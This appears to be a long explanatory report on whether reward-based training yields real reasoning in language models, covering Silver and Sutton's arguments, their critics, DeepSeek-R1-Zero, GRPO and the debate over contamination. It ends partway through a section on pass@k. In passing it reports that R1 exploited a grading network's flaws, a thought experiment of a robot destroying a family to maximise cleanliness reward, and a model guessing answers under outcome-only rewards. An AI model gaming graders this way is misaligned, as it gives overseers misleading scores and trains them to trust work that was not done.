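# Can training on reward produce genuine reasoning? The evidence on causal, logical and common-sense understanding in AI models

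## The claim that reward is enough for reasoning, and the objection to it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the outcome, and changes so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. RL produced programs that beat champions at Go and chess, and AI companies now use it to train language models on mathematics and programming problems.

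Researchers disagree about whether training on reward can produce reasoning. Some of the people who built the field think it can, arguing that a system that reasons well will get more reward than one that does not. Critics answer that reward only makes a model's existing behaviors more frequent, or that the networks inside language models lack what is needed to handle causes, logic and common sense.

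### Building a language model

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) to reduce the error. For a token x_t the error is −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), which is small when the network gave the true token a high probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both patterns.

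RL comes afterwards. The dispute centres on RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. Suppose the model writes sixteen attempts at 17 × 24. The program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in 408 and 0 to the rest, and the update then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where x is a problem, y is an attempt the model samples, and r is the program's score. Nobody shows the model how to multiply during this training. If all sixteen attempts fail, the model doesn't change because all the scores are equal, and much of the later argument stems from this.

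In its attempts, the model usually writes intermediate steps before the final answer (20 × 17 = 340, 4 × 17 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408). These steps are called its chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a long chain gives a network with a fixed number of layers many more rounds of computation. The checker normally grades only the final answer.

### The argument from reward

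The general claim is older than reasoning models. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied it to every kind of intelligence, in animals as well as machines. David Silver led RL research at Google DeepMind, and his co-author Richard Sutton later shared the Turing Award for laying the foundations of RL.

The setting has an agent and an environment. At each moment, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on its whole history of observations and actions. The environment includes everything outside the decision-maker, even the agent's own body, and responds with the next observation. Each observation includes a reward, which is a single number, and the agent's task is to maximize the total reward over time.

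1. A single number, added up over time, can represent a very wide range of goals.
2. The natural world is so complex that an agent cannot collect much reward there without perception, memory, planning and many other abilities.
3. An agent that does maximise reward in such a world must therefore have those abilities, even though nobody trained each one separately.
4. Trial and error in a rich environment can, in practice, produce agents that maximise reward well.
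5. Powerful RL agents could therefore amount to artificial general intelligence.

On this view, the reward can be almost anything, because maximising it in a difficult world requires many abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. An agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects would do better if it understood how tides move pebbles, and better still if it could persuade people to help or set up a pebble-collecting company.

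The steps differ considerably in strength. It is plausible, and nearly true by definition, that a complex world rewards many abilities. The claim that agents will learn those abilities is a conjecture, as Silver and colleagues say. They do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was rewarded in Go only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new openings and handled trade-offs, such as influence against territory, that earlier programmers had struggled to define. They admit that Go is far narrower than the natural world.

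Silver and colleagues devote sections to knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation, but mention common sense and reasoning only in a list of further abilities for the reader to consider. One could easily argue that reward favours reasoning too, since an agent that can work out what follows from what will waste fewer actions. But even if an agent that reasons would earn more reward, it doesn't follow that training will produce one.

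Silver and colleagues also see limits in the methods behind today's base models. They argue that prediction gives a system no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from a fixed dataset works only for problems already largely solved in the data. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

Early replies mostly attacked the breadth of the claim. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called it circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at goals, then reward maximisation explains intelligence about as well as a "sleep-inducing virtue" explains the effect of opium. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, discussed the original paper's example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot could do very well by destroying the utensils, the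 pets and the family, so a human designer has to add constraints to prevent this. Reducing reward to a single number is also a problem, because animals balance hunger, pain and company on different timescales, and no fixed weighted sum captures every way of ranking such aims. The last two objections concern motivation and safety more than reasoning, but the charge of circularity applies to reasoning too. If "reasoning" means whatever earns reward on reasoning tasks, RL produces it by definition, so a real test needs a standard defined independently of reward.

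### Reasoning in the "era of experience"

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton applied the idea to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* and added the missing discussion of reasoning. They start from the fact that a language model can add tokens to its own context and read them back. In principle, this makes it a universal computer, able to run any algorithm before it answers, given enough time and memory. They add that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for this, and that a system that learns how to think from experience might find a more efficient one.

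The universality claim is about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters and as much room to write as it needs. Mathematicians have proved results about this, but those results don't show whether training will find the right setting.

Silver and Sutton themselves think an agent needs contact with the world as well as internal computation. A model that imitates human thought, or earns reward for agreeing with human experts, may inherit the experts' mistakes. They suggest that a machine trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making predictions, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that couldn't test its ideas this way, they write, would become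 "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

To fix this, they argue that rewards should come from measurable consequences, such as a resting heart rate or the strength of a new material, instead of from a rater's opinion of a proposal. The agent should also learn a world model, an internal representation it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A health assistant with a world model could predict how a user's sleep would change if it suggested joining a gym or recommended a podcast, and choose between them. The agent corrects the model when its predictions fail.

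RLVR as companies practise it meets these conditions only in part. Silver and Sutton cite results of this general kind with approval, including DeepSeek's work on reasoning and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. But their warning about inherited error applies to checkers that compare an answer with a key written by people, though not to those that run the code or verify the proof. Neither kind of checker gives the model experience of the physical world. So if RLVR failed, that would not refute the essay, and if it succeeded, that would support only some of it.

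### The objection

In *Entry #3*, a 2025 blog post about the essay, the software engineer Gerard Sans argues that expecting reasoning to emerge from scaled-up experience "mistakes optimization for cognition", given that current architectures have no causal or logical mechanisms. He says transformers lack causal reasoning, logical inference, common sense and tacit knowledge (the know-how that people have but cannot spell out), and that the essay does not explain how RL would make up for this.

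Sans calls the lack "documented" but cites no study of it. The post relies on a single 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In Sans's summary, it found that many reported gains from RL on reasoning tests were statistically fragile, and that RL often failed to beat plain fine-tuning on worked examples. Those findings are a good reason to distrust test scores from the period, but they have little bearing on whether a transformer can represent a cause.

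The slogan also combines three claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that RL only makes some of a model's existing behaviours more common and creates no new ones. The second is that transformers contain nothing that represents causes or carries out inference. The third is that more experience will not supply what is missing, however long the model trains and however real the consequences of its actions are.

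Roitblat's 2021 essay in TechTalks argues much more fully that RL only selects. In evolution, mutation and recombination supply the variation that natural selection acts on. RL raises the probability of actions, but "those actions must already exist for them to be selected". A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, whatever the reward. AlphaZero began with the rules of the game, a representation of the board, a list of legal moves and a method for searching through them, although its makers describe it as starting from a blank slate. It could not have discovered that Go is a game, or tried piling up the stones. Roitblat holds that general intelligence includes devising one's own representation of a problem, and that people had devised the representation in every RL success up to then.

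This is a serious argument, and the mechanics of RLVR partly support it, since a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. But the argument's strength depends on what counts as an existing action. A language model's actions are tokens, and every possible proof is a sequence of tokens, so in one sense every proof "already exists" and the claim is empty. Suppose instead that the actions are steps of reasoning. If a solution takes twenty steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole chain right about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model gets the chain right about 36 per cent of the time. Training has then put the solution within practical reach, even though the base model could already produce every step. This change can be described as selection or as a new ability, and the arithmetic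 is the same. However, a chain that succeeds once in a million attempts will hardly ever be rewarded, so the model would have to learn the steps on easier problems first.

Even if the selection argument is entirely correct, the trained model could still reason. If predicting human text had already produced the ability to reason, selection would be enough to make it reliable. Critics who deny that the trained model reasons at all also need the claim about architecture, and they have to square that claim with the chain of thought. The fixed number of layers limits how much computation a transformer can do for one token, but it doesn't impose the same limit on a model that may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

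### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Silver now runs a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on the view that reward is enough. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2025, according to Physics World, Silver said that supplying a machine with human knowledge does not answer the deepest question for AI, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". Silver then left DeepMind to lead the London company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in its first round and has committed itself to reaching superintelligence through RL. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation of people. That goes beyond the 2025 essay, which left room for language models. Experiments on language models therefore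 cannot settle whether Silver is right, because those models all start from human text.

Sutton agrees about reward and experience but is blunter about language models, estimating that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton and Javed defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant correction. A model whose parameters stay frozen after training cannot make those corrections. The two have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In a July 2026 talk reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton complained that the field treats world models as low-level physics simulators, and said a proper one should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be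 happy?" Sutton conceded that no one can build the proposed system yet and that general AI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, was only partly persuaded. He replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is itself a kind of RL in which each episode is one token long, and that a model that starts from imitation can go on to learn from real outcomes. Patel expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. If that is right, the disagreement over the starting point is about efficiency.

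Other researchers want different architectures. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* noted that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was pressing for alternatives to language models when the 2025 essay came out. LeCun's preferred design learns to predict how situations develop, rather than which word comes next, and plans with those predictions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules alongside them. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) offers some support for the symbolic side. It describes a program with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain a set of examples. The program solved about 13 per cent of a hard set of visual puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost, and did better still when combined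 with a neural system. This suggests that symbols can help, but a low score on one set of puzzles cannot show whether networks need them.

Another view is that pretraining supplies the abilities and reward brings them out. This is Roitblat's selection argument, except that the raw material comes from a network trained on a large share of what people have written, rather than from a programmer with a list of legal moves. Someone who holds this view can accept that models reason but attribute the ability to pretraining. The natural test is to give the base model many attempts at the problems its RL-trained version solves, and count how many it solves at least once.

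### Three standards for reasoning

Sans proposes no test to distinguish optimisation from cognition, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of reasoning. Most experiments in this area rely, explicitly or implicitly, on one of three standards.

The most common test of genuine reasoning is success on problems that are new to the model. A pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam can score full marks on it without understanding the questions. The same concern applies to language models on a larger scale, because their training data may contain the test questions or answers, a flaw that researchers call contamination. Problems can be new to different degrees, from a familiar problem with different numbers to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

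A stricter standard requires a system to keep succeeding when the wording or content of a problem changes. Someone who can work out the price of six apples can do the same for six pears, and an irrelevant remark about the weather should make no difference. Similarly, "All birds can swim; a sparrow is a bird; so a sparrow can swim" is a valid argument with a false premise, and a system that reasons by form should accept that the conclusion follows. People don't meet this standard perfectly either, since they judge arguments more leniently when they already believe the conclusion.

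The third standard requires that the steps, whether written in the chain of thought or internal to the network, produce the answer. A model may write out steps but reach its answer in some other way. One test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A pocket calculator can multiply pairs of numbers that nobody has multiplied before, by steps that actually produce the result, but it can't handle a problem stated in words. A language model might solve new problems however they are worded, even though its written working has little to do with how it reached the answers. So a claim that a model "can" or "cannot" reason means little unless we know which standard the experimenter applied.

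### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing is about association. If most people in the street are carrying umbrellas, rain is quite likely, and we can learn this from a record of past days alone. The probability of rain given that one observes umbrellas is written P(rain | umbrellas).

Doing, or intervention, means deliberately changing something. Handing everyone an umbrella would not make rain more likely, even though umbrellas and rain have gone together in the past. Pearl writes the probability of rain after this intervention as P(rain | do(umbrellas)), where "do" marks something that a person brings about. It differs from P(rain | umbrellas), the probability of rain when people are seen with umbrellas, because dark clouds lead people to take umbrellas and also bring rain. Such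 a common cause is called a confounder, and it can make two things vary together when neither affects the other.

Imagining means reasoning about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose Anna left her umbrella at home and got soaked. To judge whether she would have stayed dry with it, we have to keep everything else about that day the same, including the rain and wind, change only whether she took the umbrella, and work out the consequences.

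Answers on a lower rung do not generally determine answers on a higher one. You cannot tell from the record alone, however many days it covers, whether umbrellas cause rain or clouds account for both. That takes an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. This gives some support to the critics' doubt about experience, because a base model learns from text it did not influence, which seems to be pure seeing. But text contains many reports of experiments and explanations of what would have happened otherwise, so even a model that learns only by prediction is trained on material from all three rungs.

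RL partly changes this, because an agent that chooses its own actions and observes the results is intervening. Silver and colleagues write that interaction yields "a wealth of information about cause and effect". In RLVR, though, a model can intervene only on its own text. It learns how its score changes when it writes one step in place of another. It still has to learn from what others have written what happens to the people in the street when someone hands them umbrellas.

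## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: long reasoning learned from right-or-wrong rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a language model that had learned through RL alone to write long solutions to mathematics problems. Developers usually fine-tuned a base model on worked solutions before applying RL. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human ways of solving problems would narrow what the model tried. During training, the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The main question is how much of this ability the base model already had.

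### How DeepSeek trained the model

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that the company had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Every question came with a prompt that told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Nature, 2025).

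The training was RLVR with one addition, a separate reward of equal weight for following the required format. In mathematics the checking program compared the answer with a key, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists about 26,000 reasoning problems in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

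DeepSeek also chose not to use a second neural network to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in long training tends to find and exploit a grader's flaws. This happened when the company trained a later model, R1, with a network that graded helpfulness. R1's grades went up while it got worse at programming.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which would have cost roughly $202,000 to rent.

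The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils with 30 problems that have whole-number answers. The model's single attempts were right 15.6 per cent of the time at the start of RL and 77.9 per cent at the end. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7 per cent. Some early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0 per cent for single attempts instead of the 77.9 in Nature. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

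### GRPO, step by step

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers, all in the required format, and two are right. Only correctness then affects their scores.

1. The program gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Here it is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = 0.433.
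3. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is A = (reward − mean)/standard deviation. Right answers get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and wrong ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
4. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these scores.

Two safeguards keep the changes small. The method multiplies each score by ρ, the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and ignores any further gain once ρ leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, for an ε the developers choose. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Each answer therefore contributes min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD, where D measures the drift and β scales the penalty. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from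 its starting point over the whole run.

Every token in an answer shares the same score, so a right answer that contains a pointless detour also makes the detour more likely. But over millions of answers, a habit that appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones becomes more common. If answers that include an arithmetic check are right 30 per cent of the time and those without one are right 20 per cent of the time, checking will become more common, even though nobody rewards it directly.

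The scores also depend on how many answers in the group are right.

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large score, which helps the model learn from hard problems. But if every answer is wrong, the formula gives 0/0, which programmers treat as 0, so the model learns nothing.

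The base model's chance of success therefore matters a great deal. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16. For p = 0.1 that is 81 per cent, and for p = 0.01 it is 15 per cent. For a solution that succeeds once in a million attempts, like the twenty-step chain in the previous section, the model would need about 62,500 groups to find one success. DeepSeek-V3-Base was right about one time in six on AIME problems, so RL had successes to reinforce on such problems from the start. Harder problems could become solvable later, once practice on easier ones had raised p.

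### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training to thousands of tokens, although nobody told it to write at length. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation. However, their method section also reports that DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and that both length and accuracy jumped. So the training favoured longer answers, but the developers allowed part of the growth by raising the limit.

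DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. Longer answers may explain some of that increase. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

The best-known example comes from a partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides twice, reached an equation containing x⁴, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the beginning. A real insight at that point would have been to treat the equation as a quadratic in a and solve for a, which gives a = x² + x + 1 as the case that fits. But the example in the paper breaks off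 while the model is repeating the same squaring, so readers cannot tell whether the second attempt went better.

Guo and colleagues present the episode as a sign of the "power and beauty" of RL. The episode would be strong evidence that reward can create a new way of reasoning if the base model had never done anything similar.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions. The model already wrote "Aha!" and proposed to verify its work, and in one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models tested did the same. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

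DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data helps explain this. The company says it used only web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by AI. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it concedes that the base model had seen a large amount of written reasoning. It believes this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions from which RL could pick out the good ones, which is close to the selection argument.

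Liu and colleagues trace some of the growth in length to a flaw in GRPO. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In the example above, a wrong answer scores −0.58. If it is 100 tokens long, each token takes a penalty of 0.0058, but if it is 1,000 tokens long, the penalty per token is only 0.00058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division (and the division by the standard deviation) and trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. Answers still lengthened while the reward was rising, so the flaw accounts for only part of the growth. The formula in the Nature paper treats each answer as a whole and does not show a division by length, so it is hard to know how far the criticism applies to R1-Zero itself.

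### Where "wait" comes from

RL can improve a model's accuracy at maths without teaching it to write "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained with RL directly from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still hardly used it. One of those 17 went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

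Models usually picked up the word "wait" from training data. In OLMo-3, whose developers have released every stage of its training, the word was very rare after the main pretraining. It became about a hundred times as common during a later stage of text prediction, when the developers added written-out reasoning. RL then more than doubled the rate. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples to teach it to write "wait", then applied RL. During RL, the word disappeared completely, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

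So a model's growing use of "wait" is weak evidence that it has learned to reason, and the absence of the word is no evidence that it hasn't, since a model can correct itself without any such phrase. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1-Zero's training in which this happened. In OLMo-3, however, the word was linked to actual mistakes. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error they had planted. Before RL, it wrote "wait" after 47 per cent of the solutions with an error and 20 per cent of those without. After RL, the figures were 74 and 25 per cent. RL had made the model better at using a habit it already had to flag mistakes, but also somewhat more prone to false alarms.

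These models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3-Base. The median gain also overstates the benefit of RL, and the same problem affects much of the research that followed R1-Zero.

### Why some models gain far more than others

Most attempts to repeat DeepSeek's result on a smaller scale started from Qwen models, which turned out to be unusual. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0 per cent of MATH-500 when given only the question, but none of it with DeepSeek's prompt. This is probably because Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in the pretraining, so bare questions resembled the model's training data, while the tags in DeepSeek's prompt disrupted its answers.

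If a prompt lowers a model's score before training, the measured gain from RL will be inflated. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.9 per cent with DeepSeek's prompt and 33.1 per cent with none. RL brought it to about 40 per cent in either case, a gain of 32 points with the prompt or 7 without it. The study of "wait" seems to have the same problem. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9 to 76.0 per cent on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0 per cent from the untrained model. Measured from their score, the rise is only 7 points, though the two teams sampled answers differently.

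DeepSeek's own experiment is less exposed to this problem. Of the models tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question given on its own, and DeepSeek's prompt made it more likely to answer. Some of the rise from 15.6 per cent may still come from the model learning the format.

Models in Meta's Llama family gained much less. RL barely improved Llama-3.2-3B at first, but after Liu and colleagues continued the model's pretraining on mathematical text, the same RL worked far better.

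Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), traced such differences to the models' reasoning habits. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size with identical RL on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and the Qwen model improved much more. Before RL, it already tended to check its work and back up after a mistake, while the Llama model rarely did. When they fine-tuned the Llama model on a few examples of these habits before RL, it caught up. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, which suggests that the habits mattered more than correct solutions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) later used their list of habits, with one change, to track various models' reasoning during RL.

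Training can improve a model's scores even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with random rewards and, in other runs, with rewards for wrong answers. Scores on MATH-500 still rose substantially, though the same treatment did little for Llama models. To explain the gains from random rewards, Shao and colleagues suggest that the limit on ρ in GRPO biases updates towards what the model already tends to do. In Qwen's case, that included working through problems by writing computer code, which was associated with higher accuracy.

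Wu and colleagues replied in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that contamination explained the result. Given only the first part of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5 could often complete the question and answer it, which it could not do for questions published after its release. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. Both explanations could be true, since pushing a model towards its usual behaviour will also bring out memorised answers. In either case, a higher MATH-500 score in a Qwen model is weak evidence of what reward can teach. Both teams' main results concern Qwen, so they weaken the evidence from the small replications more than the evidence from R1-Zero.

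Small test sets also make gains harder to interpret. In the 2025 study Sans relied on, Hochlehnert and colleagues found fragile gains that could shift with the random seed or the evaluation settings. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error from the choice of problems is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points. Chance could easily produce a gain of 5 points, but not R1-Zero's gain of 62.

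### Ring-Zero: the experiment at a trillion parameters

In July 2026 Tang, Cao and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, reported in *Ring-Zero* that they had repeated the experiment on a larger model. They applied RL directly to two base models, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. After the first stage of RL, the larger model scored 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024 and the smaller one 71.2 per cent, although the smaller one had trained for more steps.

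The larger model also scored 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025 and 84.2 per cent on AIME 2026. If it had mainly memorised the 2024 answers, its scores would probably have fallen much more on the newer contests, unless its pretraining data included those too.

Later stages raised the AIME 2024 score to about 94 per cent, but their training method differed from DeepSeek's. The team fine-tuned the base model on shortened solutions from the RL-trained model, and for harder problems it used a language model instead of fixed rules to check answers. The first-stage scores are therefore the fair ones to compare with R1-Zero's.

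The trillion-parameter model began to number its steps, check its results and try several approaches without being rewarded for doing so. With the 104-billion model, the team had needed a hand-designed reward to get organised steps and self-checking. Some of the new habits were less impressive: in one solution, the model couldn't settle what the question meant, so it decided to "wing it" and answer 2. A reward based only on the final answer gives a correct guess the same score as a derivation. The model also wrote of having a "brain fart". Tang and colleagues think it picked up such language from internet forums.

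Answers also grew longer on easy problems that the model already solved every time. The first stage used a version of the training method that gives longer answers more weight. In a test on the smaller model, doubling the permitted length nearly doubled the average answer length but barely raised the reward. These results support the suspicion that the training formula is partly responsible for the long answers.

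Tang and colleagues take a middle position on the selection argument. They found that RL at first widened the range of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts, and after that only made its successes more reliable. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening", but describe the discovered abilities as dormant since pretraining, and regard pretraining as a rigid upper limit on what RL can achieve. Testing that limit would require experimenters to fully control a model's pretraining data.

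One comparison suggests that RL can also stop well short of such a limit. When the team fine-tuned the 104-billion-parameter base model on solutions from an RL-trained expert, the model scored 86.2 per cent on AIME 2024, 15 points more than it had after its own RL training. The smaller network could evidently learn skills that its own RL had not produced.

### How much can one reward teach?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that right-or-wrong rewards carry too little information to teach a model very much. He estimates that each token in pretraining gives the model about 3 bits to learn from, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it learns whether it was right, which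 is at most 1 bit. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the difference is a factor of millions.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit of information, and less when the result is more predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.81 at p = 0.25 and 0.08 at p = 0.01.

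DeepSeek's figures let us test the argument on R1-Zero. The model wrote 10,400 × 512 answers, or about 5.3 million, so the correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining carried about 44 trillion bits, more than eight million times as much. The rewards supplied at most about one bit for every 126,000 parameters in the network.

This makes it very unlikely that R1-Zero learned a large body of mathematical facts from its rewards. Selecting a way of approaching problems takes far less information. Picking one out of a million takes only 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. An experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. With a prompt that suited the model, RL on simple school arithmetic problems nearly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on much harder tests. School arithmetic can hardly have taught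 the model competition mathematics, but it could have strengthened good habits.

However, by Ord's own estimate, 5.3 million bits is as much as a model could learn from about 1.8 million tokens of text, or more than a dozen novels. That could be enough to teach the model many new techniques, if the training used the information well.

A deeper difficulty is that a limit on the information a system receives does not limit how skilled it can become. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication has all the information needed to factor a large number, but still has to do the computation. AlphaZero received one reward per game, which carried at most about 1.6 bits because a game can end in a win, a loss or a draw, yet it surpassed the best human players. It used computation to search for better moves, then learned from them. A language model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers is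 also computing, and RL can reinforce what it finds this way.

Ord accepts that the figures are only upper limits, that rewards for partial success could raise them, and that much of the information in web text is worthless. Ord also accepts that RL can produce great depth in a narrow field, and mainly uses the argument to predict that RL will produce less breadth than pretraining did. R1-Zero is a poor test of that prediction because it had no training in conversation, which may partly explain why it scored only 24.7 per cent on a test of general helpfulness, compared with 87.6 per cent for the later R1.

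### Which standard of reasoning R1-Zero meets

The strongest evidence for R1-Zero is its success on new problems. It scored 88.1 per cent on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad for secondary schools, which DeepSeek says took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024. AIME 2024 is weaker evidence because it was held several months before that cutoff. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test material, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. The olympiad result shows that the model could apply what it knew to unseen competition questions, but these were of a familiar kind, so it doesn't show how the model would do on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

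R1-Zero meets the standard of success on new problems within competition mathematics, but its results leave the other two standards untested. DeepSeek did not test whether this success survives changes of wording or content. The Qwen models' performance collapsed under an unfamiliar prompt, which is a reason for doubt about base models, though RL largely restored it. The rewards also did not depend on whether the written steps produced the answer, so a high score cannot show that they did.

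## Repeated sampling tests: does reward training add anything the base model lacks?

DeepSeek's base model already answered AIME problems correctly about one time in six. R1-Zero's rise to 77.9 per cent could mean that it had learned to solve new problems, or that it had become consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Accuracy on single attempts cannot distinguish between these explanations. In 2025 a team led from Tsinghua University gave base models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that they eventually solved more problems than their RL-trained versions. Researchers still disagree about what this result means.

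### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

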